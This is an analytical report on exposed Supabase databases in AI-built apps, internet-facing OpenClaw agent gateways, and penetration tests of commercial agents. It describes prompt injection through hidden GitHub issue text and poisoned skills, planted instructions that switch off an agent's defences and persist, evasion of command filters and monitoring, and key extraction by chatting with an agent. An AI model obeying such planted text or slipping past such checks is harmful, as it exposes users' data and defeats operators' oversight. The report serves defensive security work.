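According to Origo, UpGuard's researchers stress that their scan does not show that AI built all 16,000 or so sites. A request for a table shows whether the database returns rows, but not who or what wrote the application. The data therefore do not support the researchers' other statement, quoted by Clubic, that AI coding agents created all these sites without people being aware of the configuration.

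Clubic also repeats a figure from the news site BleepingComputer that people create more than 60% of new Supabase databases with AI help. AI therefore probably had a part in many of the exposed apps, but the figure doesn't show that AI made exposure more likely. If databases made with and without AI were equally likely to be open, more than 60% of the recently created open ones would still be AI-assisted. Testing the claim would require sending the same requests to two groups of sites of similar age and size, one AI-assisted and one not. UpGuard's scan mixed the two kinds, and Crissy Field's covered only Lovable.

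Developers were also leaving many such databases open before AI tools wrote much of their code. Willison (2024) describes a security team's scan of applications on Firebase, a Google platform that lets browsers access a database directly, much as Supabase does. The team found more than 124 million unprotected records in 900 applications, including 106 million email addresses and 20 million passwords. UpGuard's results suggest that a developer's location matters too. Its researchers found better practice among European developers, which they attributed to data protection law, and more leaks in developing countries.

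There is still a good case that AI makes the problem worse. Coding agents usually create tables by sending commands, and for years Supabase left row-level security off for tables made that way. An experienced developer might have turned it on out of habit, but someone who has only described an app in plain language, a practice known as vibe coding, may not know the setting exists.

### Smaller scans and the problem of testing writes

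Several smaller scans come from companies that sell security testing, and their headline figures need particular care. The clearest example is Symbiotic's finding that 98% of apps had security flaws. Of the 1,072 apps, 1,046 lacked a "Permissions-Policy" header, which tells the browser which device features, such as the camera, a page may use. That flaw alone accounts for the 98%, and Symbiotic rates it as low-severity. Infobae reports that the scan found 39 apps, or 3.6%, with tables that anyone could read using the publishable key. That is close to UpGuard's rate, although the tests differed.

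Escape's *Methodology* reports more than 2,000 high-impact vulnerabilities in 5,600 vibe-coded apps and 175 cases of exposed personal data. If each case was a separate app, about 3% of the apps exposed personal data. The vulnerability total is not comparable with a count of readable tables, because Escape looked for many more kinds of fault, collected addresses from each site's code and traffic, and guessed common paths at scale.

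At the high end, the testing company Modern Pentest found that 28% of 107 start-ups backed by the investor Y Combinator (about 30 companies) exposed personal data. Clubic says these start-ups had built their products with Lovable, whereas Infobae mentions only Y Combinator. The sample is small and comes from one investor's portfolio, so it cannot represent app builders in general, but it suggests that funded companies make the same mistake as hobbyists.

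In January 2026, a Hacker News user called xyborg reported scanning 20,052 sites from five directories of independent products and finding 2,217 exposed domains, or 11%. The main concern was service keys left in public code, but xyborg wrote only that a "significant portion" of the flagged files contained such keys, so 11% is not the rate at which sites leak them.

The security company Red Access looked at apps that were entirely public. Axios' *AI vibe-coding apps leak sensitive data* (2026) reports that it found 380,000 publicly accessible items made with Lovable, Base44, Replit and Netlify, about 5,000 of which contained sensitive corporate data. Some of the tools published apps openly unless the user switched them to private, and search engines had indexed many of them. PPC Land's *Vibe coded apps are exposing corporate and personal data* (2026), which follows WIRED's report of the same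 research, describes the 5,000 as apps with essentially no security controls, of which close to 2,000 exposed private data. PPC Land's count of exposures is therefore less than half of Axios' count. Row-level rules would not necessarily have helped, because many of the apps had no login page.

Most of these scans don't cover write exposure, but Symbiotic's reports 172 cases where a stranger could delete data, compared with the 39 apps with readable tables. This is strange because Postgres normally applies the read rules too when a request asks it to delete particular rows, so few tables should let a stranger delete rows but not read them. Some of the gap may come from counting different things, such as tables in one case and apps in the other.

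The way the scanner tested deletion could also explain why it found more "deletable" tables than readable ones. Deleting real rows on a thousand strangers' sites would be irresponsible, so the obvious safe test is to request the deletion of a row that doesn't exist. Under the older default grants, Postgres returns no error for such a request, whether the access rules are missing or working. If the scanner treated the lack of an error as permission, it would have counted well-protected tables as open. Symbiotic withholds the names of the sites, so outsiders cannot repeat the requests.

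To test writes only on their own records, researchers would have to register an account on each of 300,000 sites, which is impractical and would breach many sites' terms of use. UpGuard's count is therefore only indirect evidence of write exposure. Many tables without RLS are probably also open to changes, but a table exposed by a badly written read rule may still block them. Clubic reports that some developers in UpGuard's sample had turned RLS on but written poor rules, but does not say how many.

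### CVE-2025-48757 and Lovable's objection

An earlier scan led to an entry in the CVE catalogue, the public list of known software vulnerabilities. In March 2025 a developer reported that sites made with Lovable often lacked working access rules. His scan found serious flaws in 170 of 1,645 Lovable apps, or about 10%. Semafor's *The hottest new vibe coding startup Lovable is a sitting duck* identifies him as Matt Palmer, who worked for Lovable's competitor Replit, while Clubic and Infobae call him Matt Turner. Replit stood to gain from bad publicity for Lovable, but Crissy Field found the same kind of fault in a much larger set.

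Intruder's *CVE-2025-48757* (2025) reproduces the CVE entry, which describes an insufficient row-level security policy in Lovable up to April 15, 2025. The flaw lets attackers without an account read from or write to any table of the sites that Lovable generates. It has a severity score of 9.3 out of 10, with the threat to confidentiality rated high and the threat to the accuracy of the data rated low. The low rating is odd, since attackers can write to any table.

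The CVE entry also records that Lovable disputes it, arguing that each customer accepts responsibility for protecting their own application's data. Part of the disagreement is about what a CVE is for. An entry normally names a defect in a product, which the supplier fixes by issuing a new version. Here the product is a hosted tool, and the defect is in the thousands of separate applications it produced. Even if Lovable changed its tool on April 15, every open database made before then would stay open until its owner, or someone acting for the owner, changed the access rules. Readers therefore can't use the entry's cut-off date to tell which sites are safe.

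Lovable's argument would be stronger if its customers wrote the access rules. Its tool generates the application from a description, including the tables, and the flaw is that the tool left out rules or got them wrong. A contract can make customers legally responsible for the flaw, but it doesn't give them the knowledge to find it.

Lovable responded to the criticism by adding a security scan that runs before an app goes live. According to the vulnerability report, as Semafor describes it, the scan only checked whether access controls were on, not whether they were correct. TechRadar's *Lovable accused of hosting malware-ridden apps exposing thousands of users* reports that the researcher Taimur Khan found 16 vulnerabilities in an education app that Lovable had showcased. The vulnerabilities exposed more than 18,000 user records. The main fault was inverted logic, which blocked signed-in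 users and let in people who weren't signed in. A scan that checks only whether access controls exist would pass that app, but a person would notice the fault the first time they tried the app both signed in and signed out.

### Tables made in the editor and tables made by code

Developers create Supabase tables mainly by filling in a form in its visual editor or by sending a command, either from a file of database changes or through a programming interface. According to Clubic and Infobae, after the report of March 2025 Supabase turned RLS on by default for tables made in the editor but not for tables made by code. Coding agents such as Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex create tables by code, so the default covered the people most likely to check the setting but not the agents, which were creating a growing share of the tables.

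In 2026, Supabase began to require explicit grants, but these don't turn on row-level security for tables created by code. A table's protection therefore depends on when and how it was created.

| How the table was made | RLS | Grants | If the developer does nothing more |
|---|---|---|---|
| By code, under the old default grants | Off | Automatic | Anyone with the publishable key can read and change it |
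| In the editor, with RLS on by default, under the old default grants | On | Automatic | The key returns no rows |
| By code, under the 2026 default | Off | None | The Data API returns an error |

Clubic notes that tables made through the API still did not have RLS on by default on September 25, the date it gives for the publication of UpGuard's report. This is accurate but omits that such tables were already closed by default in projects created since May 30. In older projects, new tables made by code stayed open by default until the switch on October 30, which Abbi Labs confirms took place.

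Existing tables keep their access, so the switch does not protect the 16,326 databases that UpGuard found. Repeating UpGuard's test on only projects created after May 30 would show how often developers or their coding agents undo the new default by granting access to everyone.

### Who is responsible for the configuration

Supabase's chief information security officer, Bil Harmer, told TechCrunch that the company had not had access to UpGuard's research, but that its projects are "secure by default". Infobae reports his view that security is a shared responsibility, in which Supabase provides safe defaults and tools and customers control their projects' configuration. He added that Supabase notifies affected customers when it detects a problem. When he spoke, in September 2026, "secure by default" was true of new projects and of tables made in the editor, but not of tables made by code in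 projects created before the end of May, which probably accounted for most of the sites UpGuard tested.

Lovable told Crissy Field that this is a known, industry-wide configuration problem with the use of Supabase. Lovable therefore attributes the fault to its customers and to the way people use Supabase. Supabase, in turn, leaves configuration to its own customers, including people who use Lovable. The person left responsible for securing the database may only have typed a short description of the app they wanted, such as a booking page.

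The companies have a point, since only the owner of an application knows which tables should be public. Neither company can close every readable table without breaking menus, blogs and event listings. Crissy Field also leaves the job to the owner, advising that an expert review the access permissions before an application handles confidential data.

Most owners don't act when told about a fault. After the Firebase scan, only 24% of the site owners the researchers contacted fixed it. Nothing suggests that people who have never seen their own database would do better, though that scan covered another platform and an earlier group of developers. UpGuard also notified the owners of the most exposed applications, presumably including the operator of a SIM farm. Secure defaults protect data even if owners never read such a message. Greg Pollock, UpGuard's research director, similarly criticized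 Supabase for designing its platform to be easy for coding agents, and said it was not the first company to choose convenience even though users make mistakes as a result.

Alex Stamos, the chief information security officer at SentinelOne, would go further. He told Semafor that the best practice is to keep users from accessing the database directly and have the application decide what each user may see, then fetch it. This removes both the publishable key and the missing-RLS fault. But developers must then write the server program that Supabase lets them skip, and an AI tool can make access-control mistakes there too, such as inverting the check as it did in the education app.

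Supabase and Lovable could also learn far more than any outside scanner. Supabase can see which tables in every project have RLS off and grant access to signed-out visitors, without guessing names or reading any rows. Lovable knows which applications its tool generated and when. Together they could count the tables at risk, compare AI-generated projects with others of the same age, and contact the owners directly. They still could not tell which tables were public on purpose, but they could start with those whose names suggest sensitive data, such as "passports".

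## OpenClaw gateways reachable from the internet

Most Moltbook members run OpenClaw, an open-source agent program that each owner installs on their own computer. Nobody can look up the settings of every copy, as Supabase can for the databases it hosts, so researchers have to search the internet to count the copies that are open to strangers. The counts they published in early 2026 range from a few hundred to about half a million.

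404 Media's *Silicon Valley’s Favorite New AI Agent Has Serious Security Flaws* reports that the developer Peter Steinberger released OpenClaw in November 2025 as Clawdbot. He renamed it Moltbot on January 27, 2026, after Anthropic complained that the name was too close to Claude, and it became OpenClaw later that week. Early reports use all three names.

### What a stranger gets from an open gateway

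OpenClaw's gateway comes with a control panel, which is a web page. According to Breached Company, the owner uses it to change settings, inspect conversations and manage keys. A stranger who enters the panel can get the model key, the tokens for chat services, the secrets for other connected accounts and the message history. The stranger can also run commands on the owner's computer, which Moltbook's open database did not allow.

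VentureBeat reports that OpenClaw kept its memory, passwords and months of conversation in plain text files, which any other program running under the owner's account could read. In *OpenClaw (ex-Moltbot (ex-Clawdbot))*, João Cruz, a researcher at the security company Bitsight, describes getting a key out of his own installation just by chatting with the agent. He first asked for its configuration file, which mentioned Anthropic but did not contain the key. When he asked for the key itself, the agent searched its settings and other likely places until it found it. Someone who can only chat with an agent may therefore obtain keys that the control panel doesn't display.

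### How O'Reilly found the control panels

O'Reilly, who also found Moltbook's open database, runs a security testing firm called Dvuln. He used Shodan, a search engine for machines and services reachable from the internet. According to VentureBeat, he searched for "Clawdbot Control", the title of the control panel's page, and got hundreds of results within seconds. Eight were completely open, so anyone could run commands. Another 47 had a working login, and the rest were partly exposed through badly configured proxies or weak passwords.

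VentureBeat presents these numbers as a breakdown of the hundreds of gateways. But O'Reilly said in an interview with The Register, quoted in the blog post *Deploying Moltbot (Formerly Clawdbot)* (2026), that the eight were among the instances he had examined by hand. He did not say how many he had examined, so the eight cannot be used to estimate a share of all gateways.

MITRE (2026), the organisation behind ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems, dates the discovery to January 25. It reports that a researcher, whom it does not name, read credentials for connected applications in a configuration file, then prompted the agent through its chat window and gained full administrator rights inside the container where it ran. MITRE does not say whose gateway this was. If it belonged to a stranger, the test was more intrusive than Wiz's edit of a Moltbook post.

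### Why outside visitors looked local

By default, the gateway accepts connections only from the computer it runs on. Censys' *OpenClaw in the Wild* adds that the project's documentation recommends an encrypted tunnel for remote access. VentureBeat's statement that the defaults left the gateway's port open to the public internet is misleading, because owners had to take a further step to expose it.

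Many took it, since an assistant that can be reached only from home is much less useful. Cruz followed the steps an ordinary owner would take. An owner who sets the gateway to accept outside connections gets an error, because the control panel treats an unencrypted page from another machine as unsafe. One way around the error is a setting that stops checking the owner's device and requires only a password or token. OpenClaw accepted the single letter "a" as a token. Another way around the error is a reverse proxy, a program that receives requests from the internet and passes them to a second program, in this case on the same machine.

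Running the gateway behind a proxy could remove the login altogether. The gateway automatically approved connections from its own machine as the owner's. When a proxy on that machine forwarded visitors' requests, they appeared to come from the machine itself, so the gateway gave every visitor the owner's access.

Proxies often add a header to each request showing where it originally came from. Pillar Security's *Caught in the Wild* reproduces the faulty code, which ignored such headers when deciding whether a visitor was local. After O'Reilly reported the fault, Clawdbot's *fix(gateway): prevent auth bypass when behind unconfigured reverse proxy* changed the test. If a request carries proxy headers and the owner has not listed that proxy as trusted, the gateway no longer treats the visitor as local, and if login is off it refuses the connection. Judging by the code that Pillar Security prints,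 even with this rule the gateway would have mistaken a proxy that adds no such headers for the owner.

The gateway's handling of proxies caused more problems later in the year. According to OSV's *GHSA-2rgf-hm63-5qph* (2026), a March advisory, the gateway took the visitor's address from the start of the header, which let visitors supply a false one. SecureLayer7's *CVE-2026-53832* covers a login mode where the proxy tells the gateway who the user is. The gateway checked that this message came from a trusted address, but when the proxy runs on the same machine as the gateway, every other program on that machine has the same address. Since version 2026.5.18, the gateway has refused identity messages from its own machine unless the owner allows them.

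### From hundreds to half a million

The published counts come from very different searches. The Decoder reports a count by an X user, fmdz, and PointGuard AI's *OpenClaw/Moltbot Agent Control Plane Exposure* cites it alongside Breached Company's count. Censys and Bitsight scan the whole internet as a business. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find 40,000+ Exposed OpenClaw Instances* gives figures from the security company SecurityScorecard, and Heal Security's *15,200 OpenClaw Control Panels with Full System Access Exposed to the Internet* gives a different snapshot by the same team. *ASTELD* (2026), a paper that proposes a way to classify agents, repeats the largest number from another source.

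| Who counted, and when | Number | What they counted |
|---|---|---|
| O'Reilly, about January 25 | Hundreds | Pages with the control panel's title |
| fmdz, late January | 954 | Open gateway ports |
| Breached Company, late January | Over 1,100 | Answers on the default port |
| Censys, January 31 | 21,639 | Pages with the control panel's title |
| Bitsight, January 27 to February 8 | Over 30,000 | Different instances on the default port, added up over the period |
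| SecurityScorecard, first snapshot | 40,214 | Instances, at 28,663 addresses |
| SecurityScorecard, other snapshot | 42,900 | Addresses |
| Live checks cited in *ASTELD*, late March | About 500,000 | Instances facing the internet |

Much of the rise is real. Censys saw the number grow from about 1,000 to over 21,000 in less than a week, and Cruz's daily scan found 177% more instances on January 28 than the day before. Running two scans a few days apart could therefore change the count more than using different methods.

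Port scans and page-title searches find different machines. A port scan misses a gateway whose own port is closed to the outside but which can be reached through a proxy on an ordinary web port, the arrangement that caused the fault O'Reilly reported. A title search can find that gateway, but only if it looks for the right title. Censys searched for the titles of the Clawdbot and Moltbot panels, although the first OpenClaw copies had appeared online on January 30, so it may have missed the newest ones. Some owners also use Cloudflare's tunnels, which hide the machine's address, and Censys knows of no reliable figure for how many do.

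Bitsight's total covers 13 days, so it exceeds the number online on any single day. It could also count a rented server twice if the server's address changed during that time. SecurityScorecard's first snapshot counted 40,214 instances and 28,663 addresses, and its second counted 42,900 addresses. Comparing the first snapshot's instances with the second's addresses hides an increase of about half in the number of addresses. Cruz found that a widely shared map of OpenClaw installations actually showed terrorist incidents between 1970 and 2015.

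None of the large totals measures how many gateways a stranger could read data from. Vectra AI's *From Clawdbot to OpenClaw* points out that people use "exposed" in several senses, the weakest being that something answers on a public address. The control panel's page may load for anyone but still require a token before showing any data, as Censys found for most of the 21,639 instances it counted. PointGuard AI misses this distinction when it describes over 900 gateways as reachable without authentication, but The Decoder says only that many of the 954 had no authentication.

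Finding out how many gateways are fully open would mean trying to sign in to thousands of strangers' computers. Cruz says that Bitsight did not interact with any instance it did not control, which was proper, so O'Reilly's count of eight remains the most precise published number. VentureBeat also cites a warning from the security firm SlowMist that hundreds of gateways exposed keys and private chats without requiring a login. O'Reilly's manual inspection suggests a lower number, though he checked only some of the gateways.

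Pillar Security set up a decoy gateway and saw attackers probing it for the unpatched proxy fault. Bruneau, writing for the SANS Internet Storm Center, found scans in its logs that requested OpenClaw's configuration and secrets files from web servers. SecurityScorecard linked 549 exposed instances to earlier breach activity, but this does not show that the attackers got in through OpenClaw.

### CVE-2026-25253 and gateways that no scan could see

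Until the end of January, owners who followed the documentation and kept their gateway off the internet were still at risk. The control panel could read a gateway address from the link that opened it. According to OSV's *GHSA-g8p2-7wf7-98mq* (2026), the panel connected to that address without checking it as soon as the page loaded, and sent it the owner's stored gateway token.

An attacker therefore only had to get the owner to follow a prepared link, and the token would go to the attacker's server. The token is a bearer credential, so the attacker could use it to connect to the victim's gateway, loosen its restrictions and run commands on the machine. Keeping the gateway local did not help, because the connection started in the owner's browser, which could already reach the gateway. A strong token did not help either, because the attacker stole it and did not have to guess it.

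The panel did not check where it was about to send the token. Snyk's *Credential Exposure Affecting openclaw package* (2026) credits André Baptista and Mav Levin with the finding and dates its disclosure to January 30. Version 2026.1.29 made the panel ask the owner to confirm any new gateway address first. This stops the silent theft, but an owner may still click through the prompt. The project's fix was stricter for a related fault, in which a tool could send the gateway to an unchecked address. OSV's *CVE-2026-26322* explains that from version 2026.2.14 such an address must be the local gateway or one the owner has already configured.

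CVE-2026-25253 also makes the totals of "vulnerable" gateways hard to interpret. SecurityScorecard classed 12,812 of its 40,214 instances as open to remote takeover, and 63% as vulnerable in some way. If the 12,812 include copies with this flaw, a stranger still could not take those over without the owner's click. Outdated copies that were not reachable from the internet were just as open to the attack, but they do not appear in any scan.

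### IBM's reading of the defences

OpenClaw's code contains more protection than the scans suggest. In *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems*, Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues at IBM Research (2026) analysed the code as it stood in February, though most of the paper concerns company-built agents.

OpenClaw relies mainly on allowlists, which block anyone or anything not listed. The gateway accepts connections only from networks the owner selects. New devices must pair with the control panel, and strangers must pair before sending the agent direct messages. In group chats, only listed people can give the agent instructions. Plugins and tools have allowlists too. Tools and browsers can also run in a sandbox, a Docker container that isolates them from the rest of the computer. A rule-based audit checks the settings for known mistakes.

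According to the IBM team's summary, plugins have an allowlist but no sandbox, and skill files have only a malware scan. MITRE describes a January test in which researchers published a poisoned skill that worked by asking the agent to do harm, without breaking any software. A scanner that looks for malicious code could easily miss such a skill.

Eykholt and colleagues also worry that owners may not use the allowlists correctly. Rules can cover the whole installation, one agent, one session or one tool, and a complicated order of precedence determines which one applies. If an owner bans a file-deleting tool everywhere, then grants one agent a broad set of tools, whether that agent can delete files depends on the order of precedence, which the owner may well have misremembered. The audit would probably not help, because both rules are valid and, like Supabase's automatic checks, it cannot detect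 what the owner intended.

By default, the main session, where the owner normally talks to the agent, ran outside the sandbox with the same rights as the owner's account, including access to OpenClaw's settings and code. The IBM team argues that instructions planted in a web page or file could therefore lead the agent to switch off its defences. They also argue that no patch can fully remove this risk, because it follows from letting an agent act as its user. They call the attack theoretical, but MITRE's account of a test by the security firm HiddenLayer in early February shows that much of it was practical. A web page caused the model to run an unrestricted tool, and a script then planted instructions that the agent would load in future sessions.

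### An audit from inside a healthcare company

Scans and code analysis don't show how an individual owner has set up a machine. *Caging the Agents* (Maiti, 2026) describes nine OpenClaw agents working at a healthcare technology company, each on its own virtual machine. A tenth agent with administrative access to all nine reviewed them. Saikat Maiti is an executive in the field and founded a security company, so the paper also advertises its approach, but the faults it lists are the healthcare company's own.

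The March 11 audit found 12 API keys in one machine's shell startup file, including a GitHub token and credentials for the company's language model. Every program started from that shell received all 12. The audit also found that every process on the machine could access OpenClaw's main configuration file, which holds the agent's stored credentials. The paper's text places this second fault on another agent's machine, but its table of findings lists it on the same machine as the keys, and a similar file elsewhere. Six of the nine machines had no serious findings.

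None of this was visible from the internet. A firewall that blocked every outside connection except the administrators' own would have hidden these machines from Censys and Bitsight, but a single malicious package or planted instruction could still have reached the keys. In an inside audit, reviewers assume that something malicious has already got in and check how much it could take.

The company fixed the four most serious findings the same day by removing keys from startup files and restricting access to the configuration files. Maiti notes that the company saved backups of the startup files, which presumably still contained the keys, and does not report that anyone replaced the keys. The new permissions block other accounts on the machine but not the agent, which has to read its own configuration and may search for a key when asked, as Cruz's agent did.

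Maiti's longer-term plan addresses this by removing the keys from the agent. A separate program holds them, adds the right one to each outgoing request and returns only the answer. A hijacked agent could still misuse the connection while it lasts, but could not copy the key for use elsewhere. In March the company was still moving towards this design, and most of the hardening it had finished concerned firewalls, logs and file permissions. Maiti acknowledges that the reviewing agent remained a risk, because anyone who took it over would have access to all nine machines.

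### The defaults by late 2026

Until January, an owner could run the OpenClaw gateway without a login. The first release under the OpenClaw name removed that option, according to release notes quoted by Cruz, but he still saw people installing the older Moltbot version afterward. New rules for proxies and gateway addresses also make it harder to leave a gateway open by accident.

Key storage and agent isolation have changed less. ClawBeat's *OpenClaw 2.0 pours glitter on slow-burning security dumpster fire* (2026), a summary of a Register article from August 31, reports that version 2.0 added a local store for secrets but does not encrypt them. The release also added a sandbox for untrusted code, which is off by default. The update mainly aimed to simplify installation, so it may bring in more owners who never look for that setting.

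In September, the OpenClaw project announced the results of an audit by the security firm Trail of Bits, which ClawBeat's *OpenClaw Completes Security Audit* (2026) summarises. The auditors confirmed 24 vulnerabilities, two of high severity and none critical, and the project says it has fixed all those that needed action. Several involved permissions that were lost during long tasks. For example, an agent could keep using access that its owner had already withdrawn, a fault that an internet scan would not find.

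Most reports by users and researchers still concern access. *Then there is prompt injection, a malicious email,* (2026), a study from October, sorted the weaknesses in OpenClaw security reports by type. Faults in login, permissions and privileges made up 35.3%, exposed data and services 18.4%, and injection 16.7%. These shares reflect what people reported, which may differ from what attackers use. The largest count of internet-facing gateways dates from late March, before the changes of May and August, so it cannot be used to tell whether the newer defaults have reduced the number of open gateways.

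## Penetration tests of company-built agents by IBM Research and SRLabs

The IBM Research team that analysed OpenClaw's defences had already examined whether similar faults appear in agents that companies build under stricter coding standards and formal review. In 2025 it ran penetration tests on two commercial agent products, which it does not name. Both let an agent run any code, with excessive privileges, unrestricted access to files and a connection to outside networks. In 2026 the security firm SRLabs took over a third company's assistant without touching the model.

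### The assistant that resolved GitHub issues

One of the products IBM tested was an assistant that resolves issues on GitHub, a site where developers store code in repositories. An issue is a post that reports a bug or asks for a change. The assistant first drew up a proposal for the user, then turned it into code changes.

The testers assumed two kinds of attacker, which makes sense for a tool that takes in text from more than one place. Anyone can file an issue on a public repository, but only someone with access to the assistant can give it a task directly. The testers had access to the code. They worked on an isolated pre-production copy of the system, so they could try attacks that would be reckless on a live service, such as breaking out of the assistant's working area onto the underlying machine.

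GitHub issues use Markdown, a simple formatting language, and the displayed page can leave out parts of what the author typed, such as comments. A model that receives the original text reads those parts too, so an attacker can file an ordinary-looking bug report with instructions that the user never sees. In IBM's test, hidden text like this changed what the assistant proposed. A user who accepts such a proposal may put the attacker's change into the code, which could then harm everyone who runs the software.

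The Hacker News' *RoguePilot Flaw in GitHub Codespaces* (2026) describes a similar weakness in GitHub's Copilot assistant. Roi Nisimi of Orca Security found that Copilot automatically processed instructions hidden in an issue, which could have let an attacker take control of the repository. Microsoft has since patched the flaw.

IBM's testers did more damage through the commands that the assistant could run. They got past a filter meant to block dangerous commands and reached the host, the machine running the assistant, where they found copies of other repositories. The assistant had copied each repository to work on it, and the copies remained accessible to later tasks. On a live service, the repositories would presumably have belonged to other users. Private code is valuable in itself, and it often contains credentials that a developer forgot to remove.

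### The platform for building agents

The other product let people build their own agents. Running code is part of such a platform's purpose, so a tester's ability to run code there is not a finding. The risk depends on what the code can reach. NVIDIA's experience suggests that developers often fail to limit this properly. Its AI red team, which tests AI systems before release, describes the execution of model-written code as one of the most serious and recurring problems it finds.

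The agents' code ran in a weakly isolated container. The container could reach outside networks, so code that obtained private data could also send it away. It held internal settings, which can reveal to an attacker what other services exist behind the platform and how to contact them. It also kept data between sessions, so an attacker could collect what an earlier session had left behind or leave a file for a later one to pick up. If one container served several customers, the leftover data would also break tenant isolation.

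None of these faults would be very serious alone in a container that held nothing of value. Together they give an attacker access to data, a way to send it out and a way to stay and collect more.

### Why user approval and command filters failed

The developers of these products relied for security on user approval, filters that looked for dangerous patterns, and the existing monitoring in their cloud environments.

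Approval failed because the model's input included text that the user did not see. She sees the issue as GitHub displays it and a proposal that reads like any other, and the planted instruction appears in neither. To catch it, she would have to read the issue's unformatted text or review every line of the proposal as if a stranger had written it, which is the work the assistant is meant to save her. Approval also covers only the actions an agent submits for it, so any commands the agent runs while preparing a proposal take effect before she has anything to approve. The IBM team criticises developers more generally for leaving security to end users who cannot fully assess the risks, or to the model itself through ambiguous instructions.

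Pattern filters failed because they check how a command is written, which does not reliably show what it does. If a filter blocks every command that contains the word "delete", an agent can write a short program that removes the file, save it under a harmless name and run that instead. A developer can forbid more patterns, but a model that writes code can always produce another version. A list of permitted commands is more secure, but it also fails if one of them can run arbitrary programs.

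A command that got past the issue assistant's filter could reach the host and the other repositories. If the assistant had run in a well-isolated container holding one repository, the command could have reached only that repository.

### Monitoring that treated the agent as a trusted colleague

The agents ran in cloud environments that had previously hosted ordinary applications. The logging and monitoring in these environments were designed to detect anomalous behaviour, and they did not flag the testers' attacks.

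This kind of monitoring relies heavily on where a request comes from. An ordinary web application has a fixed set of functions, and an attacker usually has to send it an unusual request from outside. Requests between the company's own services are much less likely to seem suspicious. The agents' actions came from those trusted internal services, so the monitoring had no external address to flag.

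An attacker could file an issue containing hidden text from home, which would look like any other visit to GitHub. Days later, an employee might ask the issue assistant to resolve it. The assistant would read the hidden text, and its service would then open files on the host or contact another internal service. Each connection would start inside the company's network and use an account that is allowed to make it. The attacker would never connect to that network, so stricter rules about outside addresses would not help. The IBM team calls this a controllable insider threat, and the assistant is much like an employee who acts on a forged memo.

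The monitoring could instead learn what the agent normally does and report departures from it. This is harder than for an ordinary application, because an agent writes and runs new code for each task. Reading forty files may be an attack or a thorough search for a bug.

To tell them apart, a security team needs to know why the agent acted. Many agents repeat a cycle in which the model writes its reasoning, takes an action and reads the result. The IBM team found that the products did not always log these steps. Without those logs, an investigator can see that the service opened a file but cannot trace this to a sentence in an issue. SRLabs' *AI Security*, a description of the firm's testing services, explains that a sandbox or network monitor records what crossed a boundary, while the program that calls the model can also record which tool the agent used and with what arguments. SRLabs therefore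 checks whether that record covers tool calls and identities, how far back it goes and whether it is still available once the agent is gone.

Better records still leave two problems. Commercial agents can spread one task over several machines and services, so someone has to combine the records. Operators also rarely stopped an agent's actions as they happened, because they did not want to hurt its performance, so the monitoring mostly helped them work out afterwards what had gone wrong.

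### What the IBM team recommends

The IBM team treats everything an agent runs as untrusted code and recommends several layers of protection. The right-hand column of the table applies each layer to the faults the team found. The team did not test these judgements about the two products.

| Recommendation | What it would probably have changed |
|---|---|
| Run the agent's code under an account with few rights, in an isolated container | A command that got past the filter would not have reached the host |
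| Allow connections only to approved destinations | Code on the agent-building platform could not have sent data to an address of the attacker's choice |
| Remove unneeded tools and data from containers and clean up the environment | Later sessions would have found no internal settings or leftover files |
| Judge each tool call by the user, the repository and the task, and have the operating system enforce limits on files | Work on one repository would not have opened stored copies of the others |
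| Check inputs and outputs for planted instructions and secrets | The assistant might have rejected the hidden issue text |
| Log the agent's reasoning, actions and results | Investigators could have traced an action to the text that caused it |

The fourth recommendation departs furthest from common practice. Companies often control access by role. If a developer's role lets her read ten repositories, an assistant working for her would inherit access to all ten. The IBM team considers this insufficient because an agent decides its actions as it goes, partly based on text from strangers. Under the team's proposed rules, an assistant resolving an issue in one repository could open only that repository, even if its user can read all ten. Hidden text in the issue could still corrupt the assistant's proposed fix, but could no longer make it fetch code from other repositories.

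Checking inputs for planted instructions is the weakest item on the list. The check searches for suspicious patterns in text, as the failed command filter did, and attackers can reword an instruction even more freely than a command. The IBM team also recommends checking that each tool request has a fixed structure and complies with policy. That seems more promising because it limits what the agent can request, regardless of the text the model has processed.

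SRLabs warns that a sandbox without internet access may still reach an internal package registry (a server that supplies software components), which may itself be connected to the internet. An operator who checks only the sandbox's own connection would miss this route.

Few development teams have experts in all of this. The IBM team therefore urges researchers to provide hardened sandboxes that developers can add with a simple call, instead of repeating advice to develop securely. Supabase changed its default grants for similar reasons. Developers would still have to decide which destinations and files an agent needs, and those in a hurry may well allow access to everything.

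### SRLabs' path from an error page to every conversation

Rehme, Piontek and Marx describe in *We don't need to hack your AI Agent to hack your AI* how SRLabs took over an AI assistant run by a large organisation. Secorvo (2026), a German security consultancy, dates their post to March 16. SRLabs states on its services page that the review was unsolicited and covered a publicly reachable system, although the post's term "routine review" could suggest a contract. The work was therefore strictly an outside review, not a penetration test.

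News about the consulting firm McKinsey had prompted the tests. In *How We Hacked McKinsey's AI Platform*, CodeWall reports that its automated testing agent used a long-known type of database flaw to reach 46.5 million chat messages on McKinsey's internal assistant. The flaw would also have let an attacker rewrite the assistant's standing instructions. These are CodeWall's own claims, and it sells this kind of testing.

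SRLabs' reviewers began with the JavaScript files of the assistant's web page, as Wiz's did at Moltbook. One file contained the address of the server behind the page, which is normal because the page needs it to send requests. The server used Django, a widely used Python web framework, and someone had left its debug mode on.

Django's debug mode helps developers find mistakes. When a request causes an error, Django returns a page showing the code involved and the values it was handling. The reviewers got such a page by sending one malformed request without signing in. It listed every URL on the server, including undocumented ones, and showed the assistant's system prompt and the server's environment variables, which included the administrator's user name and password.

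Django normally masks values whose names contain words such as "PASS" or "SECRET". The developers had named this variable ADMIN_USER_PWD, and the abbreviation may have caused this pattern filter to fail too, letting the password through.

The reviewers then signed in to Django's standard administration panel, where they could read every conversation between the assistant and its users, open the files users had uploaded, and create or delete accounts. They could also change the assistant's configuration, including its persona and model settings, so an attacker could have altered the answers that everyone in the organisation received. Rehme and colleagues say they could do this but do not report changing anything. Moltbook had the same combination of read and write exposure, but here the employees had no reason to think their conversations were on an open site.

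The panel also displayed, in plain text, still-valid tokens that Microsoft Entra ID, the organisation's sign-in service, had issued to the assistant's users. The reviewers decoded one and found that it let its holder look up the profile of anyone in the organisation's directory, which contained millions of employee accounts. They made one request to Microsoft's interface for such data, and it returned a complete profile. Nothing in the post suggests that SRLabs copied the directory.

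Switching off the single setting that opened this path would have left another way in. Rehme and colleagues say the administrator's password was weak enough to appear on Wikipedia's list of the most common passwords. The panel was open to the internet, did not require a second factor and did not limit login attempts, so anyone who found it could have guessed the password without using the error page. Storing the password in a separate vault, as Secorvo recommends for secrets, would not have made it harder to guess.

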